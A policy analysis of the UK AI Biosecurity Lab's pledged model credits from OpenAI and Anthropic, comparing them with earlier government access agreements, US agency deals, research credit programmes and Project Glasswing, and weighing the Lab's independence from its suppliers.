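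The objection is mostly right about emergencies but weaker about preparing for them. It also affects how the Lab should spend its public money. If agents suggest 2,000 promising designs a month and the Lab can test 200, more credits will only add to the backlog of untested designs. The Lab has not announced a laboratory of its own, but it could start by paying a commercial one to test its designs, as Anthropic did with Adaptyv.

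## What did earlier UK agreements with AI companies deliver?

The companies kept many of their earlier promises to the British government, but often late or only in part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised early access to their models in 2023, and AISI now tests many of them before release, although it has missed some important ones. All three later signed memoranda of understanding, which are statements of intended cooperation that normally aren't legally binding. These have led to some practical work but few published results. Most of the earlier promises were too vague to tell exactly when a company had broken them.

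### The 2023 access promises

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of the three companies. Sunak recalled that the speed of AI's development had surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star.

Sunak's *PM London Tech Week speech* (June 2023) promised £100 million for an expert taskforce on AI safety. He also said the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The Lab also began with £100 million of public money and offers from the same three companies. In both cases, the government's own statements were the main public evidence of what the companies had offered.

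The 2023 wording gave the companies a lot of discretion. "Early" access presumably meant access before a model's release, but a company could give "priority" access after release by serving the government ahead of most other users. Sunak did not name any models or dates. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was unclear what type of data the companies had agreed to share.

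The promise became more specific in November, when Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. The taskforce would become AISI, and Sunak wanted it ready to test the next generation of models in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight companies had joined the agreement, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

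The law firm Pinsent Masons explained that governments would build their own testing capacity and could still develop their own approaches to regulation. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. In practice it was voluntary, and Stan still called AISI's access voluntary in September 2026.

### How much access did AISI get?

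AISI had trouble getting access to models at first. Half a year after the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) said that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. The institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, relied on press reports and did not name the three, so it's hard to know whether they had refused or were still negotiating. AISI was also only six months old, so practical problems may explain some of the delay.

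Testing increased soon afterwards. Anthropic let AISI examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, a year after Sunak's first announcement. In November and December, AISI and its American counterpart published detailed results from joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

By 2026, AISI sometimes had better access than any other government body outside the United States. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April without releasing it to the public, AISI was the only such body to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

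The companies also benefited. AISI's testers look for ways around a model's safeguards and report what they find so the company can fix it. They have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. A company that gives AISI early access gets this expert criticism at public expense, which may explain why the arrangement grew without a law requiring it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in 2024 that testers given access to a model before release usually sent prompts through an API and could not inspect its training data. A company could also change a model after the test, so the results might not apply to the version it sold. The AI Security Institute now says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported in May that the institute's researchers received no information about how the top models were trained. Both could be true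 if the companies discuss their safety methods but not the details of training.

### When companies released models without testing by AISI

Google DeepMind confirmed to Time magazine in August 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing the model in March.

At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and other companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, published the letter.

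Google had called the March version experimental, so it could argue that the full release came later. That distinction would not have mattered much to AISI, since the public was already using the model. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) reported that civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models failed to meet its commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were building closer relationships with the testing bodies.

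That contrast ended in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, probably at the White House's request. A company's past cooperation therefore did not reliably predict whether it would give AISI its next model.

The British government said on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest models. When asked if the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Twelve days later, the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which would rely on the same companies.

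### What did the memoranda of understanding lead to?

The government signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 14 February 2025, its first with any of the three companies. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), presented the agreement as a way to improve public services and support scientific discoveries. The government said it would seek similar agreements with other leading AI companies.

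The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* covers scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for start-ups and universities, and data on how people use AI at work. It is "voluntary, not legally binding". It does not affect any binding agreements, so the two sides could still sign a contract for a particular project.

The clearest result is an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had chosen it to help build and pilot the assistant, and called this one of the first major outcomes of the memorandum. The assistant would first serve job seekers, giving them career advice and directing them to training and support. It would also remember earlier conversations if the user wanted it to.

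Anthropic's engineers were to work alongside civil servants so that the government could eventually maintain the system itself. Anthropic has promised the Lab dedicated technical staff too, and the Lab could likewise ask Anthropic to train the Lab's employees, so that it wouldn't be left with software nobody there understood if the support ended.

The announcement of a pilot came nearly a year after the memorandum and gave no results. The memorandum led to a real project, but judging whether the project helped anyone would require figures on how many job seekers used the assistant, how often its advice was wrong and whether more of them found work.

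OpenAI's memorandum followed in July 2025. OpenAI (2025) said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed it with the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to help the government meet its goals for adopting AI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* also has a security section, under which OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce the risks from advanced models. It introduces the more specific plans, including a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, with the words "may include". It has the same non-binding clause as Anthropic's memorandum.

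Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the agreement "nebulous and non-committal" and noted that it left the government free to accept an offer from Anthropic instead. That freedom is valuable because committing to one supplier in such a fast-moving market would have been unwise.

In October 2025, after signing the memorandum, OpenAI announced that the Ministry of Justice would give ChatGPT to 2,500 of its staff. It's hard to say how much the memorandum contributed, because many organisations were buying ChatGPT without one. The sale is also weak evidence of whether a company will deliver a gift, since a sale earns the company money.

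### Google DeepMind's science models and laboratory

The memorandum with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, is the closest of the three agreements to what the Lab needs. The company promised British scientists priority access to several of its AI tools for science, including AlphaGenome and the AI co-scientist. It also planned to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, where robots would make and test new materials.

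That was a firmer promise than the company made to the Lab ten months later. In 2025 it named the tools and said British scientists would get priority, but it has not named any tools for the Lab or promised it priority. The Lab's scientists presumably count as British scientists under the earlier promise, so they should ask for those tools whether or not the company makes a separate arrangement with the Lab.

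The promise of "priority" is as hard to check as it was in Sunak's 2023 speech, because scientists can't tell whether they have been given priority unless they know who else applied and how long those applicants waited. It is easier to check whether the automated laboratory has opened. That laboratory would probably be of limited direct use to the AI Biosecurity Lab, because equipment for making superconductors or battery materials is very different from equipment for growing cells.

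The AI Security Institute also signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the institute described as expanding an existing collaboration. Their planned work included monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. Google DeepMind was therefore willing to work more closely with the institute within months of the criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Company money for the Alignment Project

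AI companies have also helped to pay for research that AISI organises. In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as people intend. It started with about £15 million from public, philanthropic and corporate backers, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon offered up to £5 million of computing in addition to the grants.

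OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, the total rose to £27 million, and AISI announced a first round of grants to 60 projects. The awards came about seven months after the launch, which is quick for research funding.

OpenAI's pledge to the Lab is £100 million in credits, about eighteen times the £5.6 million in cash. If the Lab would otherwise have spent only £5 million on OpenAI's models, the cash would have been worth more to it than the credits.

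The Alignment Project also had from the start a way to turn contributions into research. AISI invited applications, experts assessed them, and the successful applicants already worked at universities or other institutions. The Lab will have to build most of this before it can make much use of the companies' contributions.

### Nvidia's $250 million of computing

The closest British parallel to the Lab's credits is a pledge from Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used for advanced AI. On 14 October 2026, ten days before the government announced the Lab, Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power for research on the safety and security of AI agents in Britain. At the exchange rate used for the Lab's funding, that is about £187 million, slightly less than the combined maximum from OpenAI and Anthropic.

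The Lab does not yet know how long its credits will last, but Nvidia will provide $50 million of computing a year for five years, through cloud companies in Britain, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). A university can use that schedule to decide how many researchers to hire.

Nvidia also named some of the recipients. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reported that part of the money would go to Imperial College London and two new research labs: BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. Most would go to the wider research community. It's not clear how other researchers will apply or who will choose between them.

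*NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in Imperial's student newspaper, reported that the college, one of the named recipients, had not provided any details of the projects or departments that would benefit. The pledge was only eight days old, so this is not a sign of trouble. But universities normally explain how they want to use equipment before they receive it, and a donor can announce a large gift of computing before anyone has worked out how much the recipients need.

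Nvidia's computing is also more flexible than model credits, since researchers can run software of their choice on it. But they have to set up that software themselves, so credits are a faster way to start using a finished frontier model.

The gift will cost Nvidia close to the full $250 million if it buys the computing time from the cloud companies at market prices, but it could cost much less if Nvidia compensates them with cheap chips. Nvidia's figure has the same problem as the Lab's £200 million, because in both cases the donor chose both the gift and how to value it.

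Narayan called Nvidia's pledge a vote of confidence in Britain's AI research, and the Treasury later used the same phrase for the credits pledged by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What is new about the Lab

| Agreement | What the company offered | Legal force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access promises, June 2023 | "Early or priority access" to models | No binding agreement announced | Pre-release tests by AISI from 2024 |
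| Bletchley agreement, November 2023 | Cooperation on testing before release | Voluntary | Many tests, but some major models missed |
| Anthropic memorandum, February 2025 | Help with public services, science and the economy | Not binding | A pilot of a GOV.UK assistant |
| OpenAI memorandum, July 2025 | Help with adopting AI; possible information sharing | Not binding | Use of ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice, though perhaps not because of the memorandum |
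| Google DeepMind memorandum, December 2025 | Priority access to science tools; an automated laboratory | Normally not binding | A research agreement with AISI; laboratory planned for 2026 |
| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | Money and computing | Terms not announced | 60 projects funded in the first round |
| Nvidia pledge, October 2026 | $50 million of computing a year for five years | Terms not announced | Too early to judge |

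The Lab's arrangement combines features that the government had previously obtained separately. The companies have stated the value of most of their help, as Nvidia did. The Lab will be outside government, like the universities that use Nvidia's computing. It will use the models for its own research, as British scientists can under the Google DeepMind memorandum, rather than test them for dangers. No earlier agreement offered an independent British organisation a stated amount of frontier model use.

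A promise with a stated value is easier to check. Nobody could measure what share of its "early or priority access" AISI had received, but the Lab will be able to see how much OpenAI credit is in its account. Anthropic's promise is harder to check because it is for "up to" £100 million. Neither figure measures whether the Lab has the right models.

Because the Lab is outside government, it may be able to hire and spend faster than a department. But AISI is a directorate of the science department, so when it lost access in September, a minister could raise the problem with Washington as a dispute between two governments. Ministers would probably do the same for the Lab if it lost access during an outbreak, but they may be less willing to do so over a delayed research project at an independent non-profit.

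The change from testing models to using them matters most. AISI needs a model for a short, intensive period around its release, and the company gets a list of faults to fix in return. The Lab will need models every day for years, and most of the benefit will go to patients, public health agencies and other researchers. The companies will gain publicity and some knowledge of how scientists use their products, but an unfixed security flaw in a model about to go on sale is a stronger reason to help with an urgent request.

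In another way, the Lab is asking for less, because it can do most of its work with models that are already on sale or available to other vetted users. Pre-release testing, by contrast, can delay a launch and expose an unfinished product to outsiders. A company under pressure from competitors could find it easier to supply the Lab than to wait for AISI to test a model.

### Do companies keep promises nobody can enforce?

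AISI's experience suggests that such promises are worth having. It had no power to compel the companies, yet it went from having no access in early 2023 to testing a model in April 2026 that no other foreign government organisation could obtain. In mid-2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's account had given some reason to expect the arrangement to collapse.

The agreements' main weakness was that AISI could not rely on getting a particular model on time. This could be a problem for the Lab too, because a model that arrived a year late would be of little use in an outbreak. Judging by these precedents, the Lab will probably receive most of the credits it can use, since they are fairly cheap for the companies to provide and withholding them would be embarrassing. It is less likely to get each company's best biology model soon after release.

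The public evidence is too incomplete to calculate how often companies kept their word. The Star noted that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the models it tested with those it asked for. Journalists reported several failures, and others may have gone unreported. AISI may also have tested models without announcing it.

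Hersey linked the companies' enthusiasm for voluntary testing to efforts to avoid strict rules in Britain and the United States. If that link is right, they may have less reason to cooperate once governments either pass such rules or clearly give up on them. A gift to a biosecurity lab is less directly connected to regulation, but it could still depend on how much the companies want the British government's goodwill.

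The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that Britain should replace voluntary access with legal powers. AISI and other regulators could then demand access to models and their training data, and block the release of unsafe models. Companies would have to comply to operate in a market of nearly 70 million people. The argument is strong where testing is meant to protect the public, because a company with a dangerous model has the most to lose from showing it to AISI.

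Such a law might not have solved the problem in September 2026, though. If the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold a model that British law required the company to hand over, Anthropic could have obeyed both governments by delaying the model's launch in Britain. AISI would not have received the model any sooner, and British customers would have had to wait for it too.

Parliament is also unlikely to force companies to give away their products, so a law of this kind would do little to secure the Lab's credits. The Lab could still make broken promises easier to spot by publishing each year how many credits each company had supplied and how long the Lab had waited for each new model, leaving out anything that would reveal sensitive research. The public has never had figures like these for AISI.

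## How does the arrangement compare with company offers to other governments and researchers?

The companies have offered other governments and researchers early access to models, cheap subscriptions and free credits, but seldom as much to a single organisation as they have pledged to the Lab. Anthropic's pledge of up to £100 million, about $134 million, is larger than the $100 million in credits it set aside for a whole programme to protect the world's software. The pledges to the Lab are vague, which is more typical, as companies often state a maximum for donated credits and rarely publish how much recipients used.

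### Testing agreements in the United States

AISI's American counterpart gets access to models in much the same way. In August 2024, what was then the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it would receive major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

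In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness. CAISI continued to work with the companies. Later that year, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

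CAISI has much less money than AISI. The Star put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million and the British government's backing for AISI at £360 million. The British figure probably covers several years, so the annual gap is smaller than it looks, but still large.

CAISI has an advantage over AISI because the leading companies are American. The White House was able to ask them in September to hold models back from AISI, and Britain had no similar influence over American testers. The Lab will have the same disadvantage as AISI, regardless of its funding.

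### Near-free offers to American agencies

The largest American agreements by number of people covered are sales at very low prices. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, agreed terms with OpenAI for ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) gives the price as $1 per agency for a year. The government had previously contracted to pay $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1 instead of $1.91 million. Anthropic soon also offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents.

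MeriTalk's *GSA OneGov Lines Up $1 Pricing on ChatGPT for Feds* reported that OpenAI's low-priced offer would include unlimited use of its advanced models for 60 days, which implies limits on those models the rest of the time.

When the introductory year ended, OpenAI began charging for use. Its new agreement with GSA took effect on 1 October 2026 and runs until the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says agencies pay no licence fee (normally $15 per user per month), get 50% off the tokens they use and have no minimum spend. OpenAI also extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, making about 23 million public employees eligible.

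Heavy users could cost the agency more than they did before the $1 offer. The old price was $191 a year, or about $16 a month. With tokens at half price, an employee who uses $32 of tokens a month at list price costs that much, and one who runs agents all day could cost far more. The comparison is rough because the old contract may have included less use.

GSA planned the first offers as a trial. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. Agencies would probably not have bought that many subscriptions at full price, so the true saving is likely much smaller.

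There is little evidence of what agencies achieved with the models, but it includes some public health work. OpenAI reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used ChatGPT for literature reviews that had taken days or months, and produced most initial reports in under 30 minutes. It also says that 92% of participating experts reported being more productive. The CDC's experts would still have had to check the initial reports, and people's estimates of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong.

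The Lab could face a similar change when its credits run out. If it were then using £20 million of tokens a year at list price, it would have to pay £10 million a year, a tenth of its total public funding, even with a discount as large as GSA's. GSA's agreement also includes the agency's own terms for protecting government data. The British government has not announced a later discount or data terms for the Lab.

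### Defence contracts and the Anthropic dispute

In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to develop prototypes for military and administrative work. Like Anthropic's pledge to the Lab, each contract set a maximum value, in this case $200 million. When it awarded OpenAI's contract, the department committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the maximum.

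Anthropic's contract led to a public fight over who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Anthropic said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

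Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. The company refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing the military six months to phase them out, and GSA ended its $1 agreement with the company. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified systems.

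Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Relations with civilian agencies had recovered by October, when Anthropic agreed on its 40% discount with GSA.

The Lab is unlikely to want Claude for surveillance or weapons. But it will work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and a similar disagreement could arise over defensive research that looks dangerous to an AI company, such as a study of how a virus could escape a vaccine. The company could reasonably refuse to help, even if the work was legal and the government thought it essential.

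The dispute also shows how long it can take to replace a model. The Defense Department allowed itself six months, even though it had contracts with three other suppliers and far more money than the Lab will have.

### American national laboratories

The US Energy Department's national laboratories are a better comparison for the Lab's daily work, because their scientists use the models for research. OpenAI has worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory since 2024 to study how AI could help people carry out biological tasks in a real laboratory, measuring both its usefulness and its risks.

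In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use. It delivered the model later that year. This is an exception, because OpenAI usually runs its frontier models itself. The company could stop sending Los Alamos newer versions, but would find it much harder to switch off the one already there.

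No company has publicly offered the Lab a similar arrangement. Britain has suitable computers, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, and a model installed on one of them could keep working even if an export ban blocked new deliveries. Running the model there would also keep sensitive questions off the supplier's systems. OpenAI might be less willing to give a copy of its best biology model to a new non-profit than to a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons and has guarded secrets for 80 years.

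Google DeepMind's offers to the two countries have been more alike. In December 2025, it promised British scientists priority access to its AI co-scientist. Later that month, it promised accelerated access to scientists at all 17 of the department's national laboratories.

If the 17 laboratories shared Anthropic's $150 million for the Genesis Mission equally, each would get about $2.9 million a year for three years. The Lab would get about $27 million a year from Anthropic if it used the company's full commitment to it over five years.

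Few results have been published here either. OpenAI says Livermore used ChatGPT to develop a preliminary fusion-research model in hours, when the work could have taken months. That is encouraging, but the model was only preliminary, and it is unclear how much work remained.

### Credits for individual researchers

Most researchers who receive free credits get far less than the Lab. An early source of such credits is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024. It pools computing, data and models from public bodies and companies, and researchers apply for a share. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety and its effects on society, and up to $250,000 for work at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered Claude to ten climate researchers.

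The pilot has supported hundreds of projects, but that total covers every kind of resource, so it doesn't show what researchers did with the companies' credits.

Anthropic's AI for Science programme has grown since then. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the company was offering up to $30,000 in credits to each of up to 50 projects, running from 1 September to 1 December 2026. The credits would total at most $1.5 million at list price. Anthropic has since announced grants of up to $50,000 per project.

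According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, the programme has backed "hundreds of projects so far". Even at $50,000 each, support for 900 projects would total $45 million, about a third of the Lab's maximum, so the pledge to the Lab could be worth more than everything Anthropic has given through this programme.

Under the rules Anthropic published in August 2026, the company can cancel or change the programme at its sole discretion, and recipients agree not to make any claim if it does. Anthropic caps its total liability at $1,000 or the value of the credits, whichever is less. Recipients must also take part in surveys and interviews, and let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising.

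A researcher with a $30,000 grant might accept those rules, but a public-interest laboratory planning its staffing around £100 million in credits should not. The size of the gift gives the laboratory good reason to ask for a proper contract.

Australia has combined a government agreement with research credits, on a much smaller scale. Its government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on AI safety, and four research institutions joined AI for Science. One of them, the Australian National University, reported a donation of 500,000 Australian dollars, which it appears to be receiving as credits. Students will use some of the credits in computing courses. A medical team is using Claude to analyse genetic data from patients with rare diseases, aiming to make diagnosis less dependent on a few specialists. The team's leader praised how quickly it could build new tools, but the university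 did not say how many patients had been diagnosed.

OpenAI's closest equivalent for biologists is the Rosalind Academic Plan, which it announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* on 15 October 2026, nine days before the British government announced the Lab. Sina Finance (2026) reported that the plan provides up to 30 free seats for 12 months. Only laboratories at American universities can apply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, and the plan includes neither API access nor API credits. Scientists can use GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's own products but can't connect it to software they have built. The Lab's offer is much better in that respect because it includes credits and Rosalind Biodefense offers free API use.

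OpenAI divides access to GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers and analysing data, and uses an older model with stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind. An organisation in the Discovery tier needs another review to move up. OpenAI's promise of its "most capable relevant models" should put the Lab in the Research tier, but the Cabinet Office did not mention tiers.

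Both tiers cover only internal work by authorised staff. Under these rules, the Lab could use GPT-Rosalind to analyse a hospital's samples, but it could not build the model into a tool for the hospital's doctors to use. Since the Lab is supposed to develop capabilities for its partners, it would need an exception.

Other free schemes have had more applicants than places. OpenAI offered academics free ChatGPT in July 2026. Its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) records more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 researchers, for the first 10,000 seats. OpenAI chose the recipients by lottery. In November, OpenAI announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would expand the offer to as many as 200,000 researchers.

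These offers may also bring in paying customers. SiliconANGLE pointed out that researchers with free accounts could introduce ChatGPT to colleagues, who might then buy subscriptions or build software that uses OpenAI's paid API. Anthropic says its free seats for scientists last 12 months and then renew at the current price. The Lab could also help the companies find customers, because its software could spread to hospitals and public health agencies.

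### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the donation most like the donation to the Lab. It aimed to let defenders find flaws in important software before attackers with similar models could exploit them. Partners received access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits, as well as $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

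Mythos Preview was expensive, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, $100 million would buy 2 trillion tokens. Anthropic's maximum for the Lab would buy more than four times as many tokens of the newer Mythos 5.2.

Many organisations shared the Glasswing credits. About 50 had access at first, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), so the average was at most $2 million each. Anthropic later added more partners. The Lab could get 67 times $2 million from Anthropic alone.

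By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified through the project by October.

There is much less evidence of repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had marked 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed, or less than 0.6%. It had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Maintainers must check each report. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

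VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it isn't neutral, and its count covers only part of the project. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without appearing in the public record. Some recent findings may also still be within the 90 days software developers customarily get before a flaw becomes public.

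Glasswing has probably done more good than the count of 217 suggests. But the project had been running for seven months, and the maintainers of open-source software could not keep up with the model. The Lab's agents could outpace its testing in the same way. With Glasswing, Anthropic at least gave some cash to organisations doing the slower work.

None of these figures shows how much of the $100 million the partners spent. If Anthropic published that amount, the Lab would have a much better idea of how quickly a large group of skilled users can use up credits.

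In September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion for cybersecurity worldwide, covering subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. It did not say how much of that would be free, so the sum is hard to compare with its £100 million for the Lab.

### How the Lab's terms compare

| Recipient and supplier | Form | Value | Duration | Binding? | Purpose | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
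| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI; OpenAI and Anthropic | Model access | None stated | Not stated | Voluntary | Safety testing | Tests before release; flaws found and fixed |
| US federal agencies; OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT subscriptions | $1 per agency | One year | Contract | Trial use | Paid use at a discount followed |
| US public bodies; OpenAI, 2026 | Discounted use | No licence fee; 50% off tokens | 27 months | Contract | Government work | Too early to judge |
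| US Defense Department; four companies | Paid prototypes | Up to $200 million each | One year for OpenAI; two for Anthropic | Contract | Military and administrative work | Break with Anthropic over terms of use |
| US national laboratories; OpenAI | Model on a government computer | None stated | Not stated | Terms not published | Research and national security | Model delivered in 2025 |
| Genesis Mission; Anthropic | Support for federal science programme | $150 million | Three years | Terms not published | Scientific research | Too early to judge |
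| NAIRR pilot; OpenAI | Credits and accounts | Up to $1.25 million | Two-year pilot at first | Voluntary | Research and teaching | Hundreds of projects across all suppliers |
| Project Glasswing; Anthropic | Credits and cash | Up to $100 million in credits; $4 million in cash | Length of research preview | Voluntary | Software security | At least 129,000 flaws verified; few visible open-source fixes |
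| AI for Science; Anthropic | Credits | Up to $50,000 per project | Three to six months in recent calls | Anthropic can cancel | Scientific research | Hundreds of projects |
| Rosalind Academic Plan; OpenAI | Free seats | Up to 30 seats | 12 months | Programme terms | University biology | Too early to judge |
| AISI; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Model access | None stated | Not stated | Voluntary | Safety testing | Many tests, with some major models missed |
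| UK government; the same three companies | Memoranda of understanding | None stated | Not stated | No | Public services, research and security | A GOV.UK pilot; some research cooperation |
| Alignment Project; several backers | Cash and computing | £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Not stated | Terms not published | AI alignment research | 60 projects in first round |
| UK researchers; Nvidia | Computing | $250 million | Five years | Terms not published | AI safety research | Too early to judge |
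| **AI Biosecurity Lab; OpenAI and Anthropic** | Credits, compute, access and support | Up to £200 million | Not stated | Terms not published | Biosecurity research | Not yet operating |

As is typical, the Lab's arrangement consists mostly of products the suppliers already sell, and part of the total is capped. Companies also normally make users of their restricted models pass extra checks. American public bodies generally know more about what they will get, but they are buying the service under contract.

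Donors rarely concentrate this much help in one place. Other large donations support dozens of organisations or thousands of researchers, so a donor can move unused credits to a recipient that needs more. If the Lab is slow to hire staff, nobody else can use its share under the companies' standard terms.

The Lab also received its pledges before it had users or an announced research plan, whereas the Glasswing partners already maintained the software they wanted to check. Two rival companies pledged the same round figure of £100 million, which suggests that they were matching each other or answering a government request rather than estimating demand.

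The lack of a stated duration is harder to excuse, because agencies using the GSA discount know it lasts until the end of 2028, and even researchers with $30,000 grants know when their projects end.

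## Can the Lab stay independent of the companies that supply it?

The Lab could stay independent of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the government has published no rules to protect that independence. Up to two-thirds of the Lab's resources, by stated value, will come from companies whose models may increase biological risk. The companies could influence what the Lab concludes about AI, become expensive to replace, or limit what the Lab can publish. Public funding and competition between the suppliers should help with the first two problems, but publication rights will depend almost entirely on the contracts.

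### Conflict of interest

The Cabinet Office wants the Lab to research biological risks "enabled by advances in AI" as well as design vaccines, and expects it to inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines. Vaccine design alone would create only a mild conflict, since OpenAI gains little when one design turns out better than another. But suppose Lab scientists found that GPT-Rosalind substantially helped someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. If they published this, ministers might restrict the model, and OpenAI would lose sales. The same scientists might be relying on OpenAI's credits for their other projects, so they might soften their conclusions or choose a less awkward question even if nobody at OpenAI complained.

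The best evidence on this kind of influence comes from medicine. In a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of 100 sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies did not look worse on standard measures of quality, so a reader could not easily have spotted the difference by checking their methods.

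Bias may not explain all of that gap, because companies may sponsor trials mainly of products they already expect to work. The comparison also fits only part of the Lab's work, because a drug company usually sponsors a trial of its own product, whereas the Lab will mostly use its suppliers' products to study something else. The evidence is most relevant when the Lab compares models, reports how much time its agents saved, or assesses whether a model could help an attacker.

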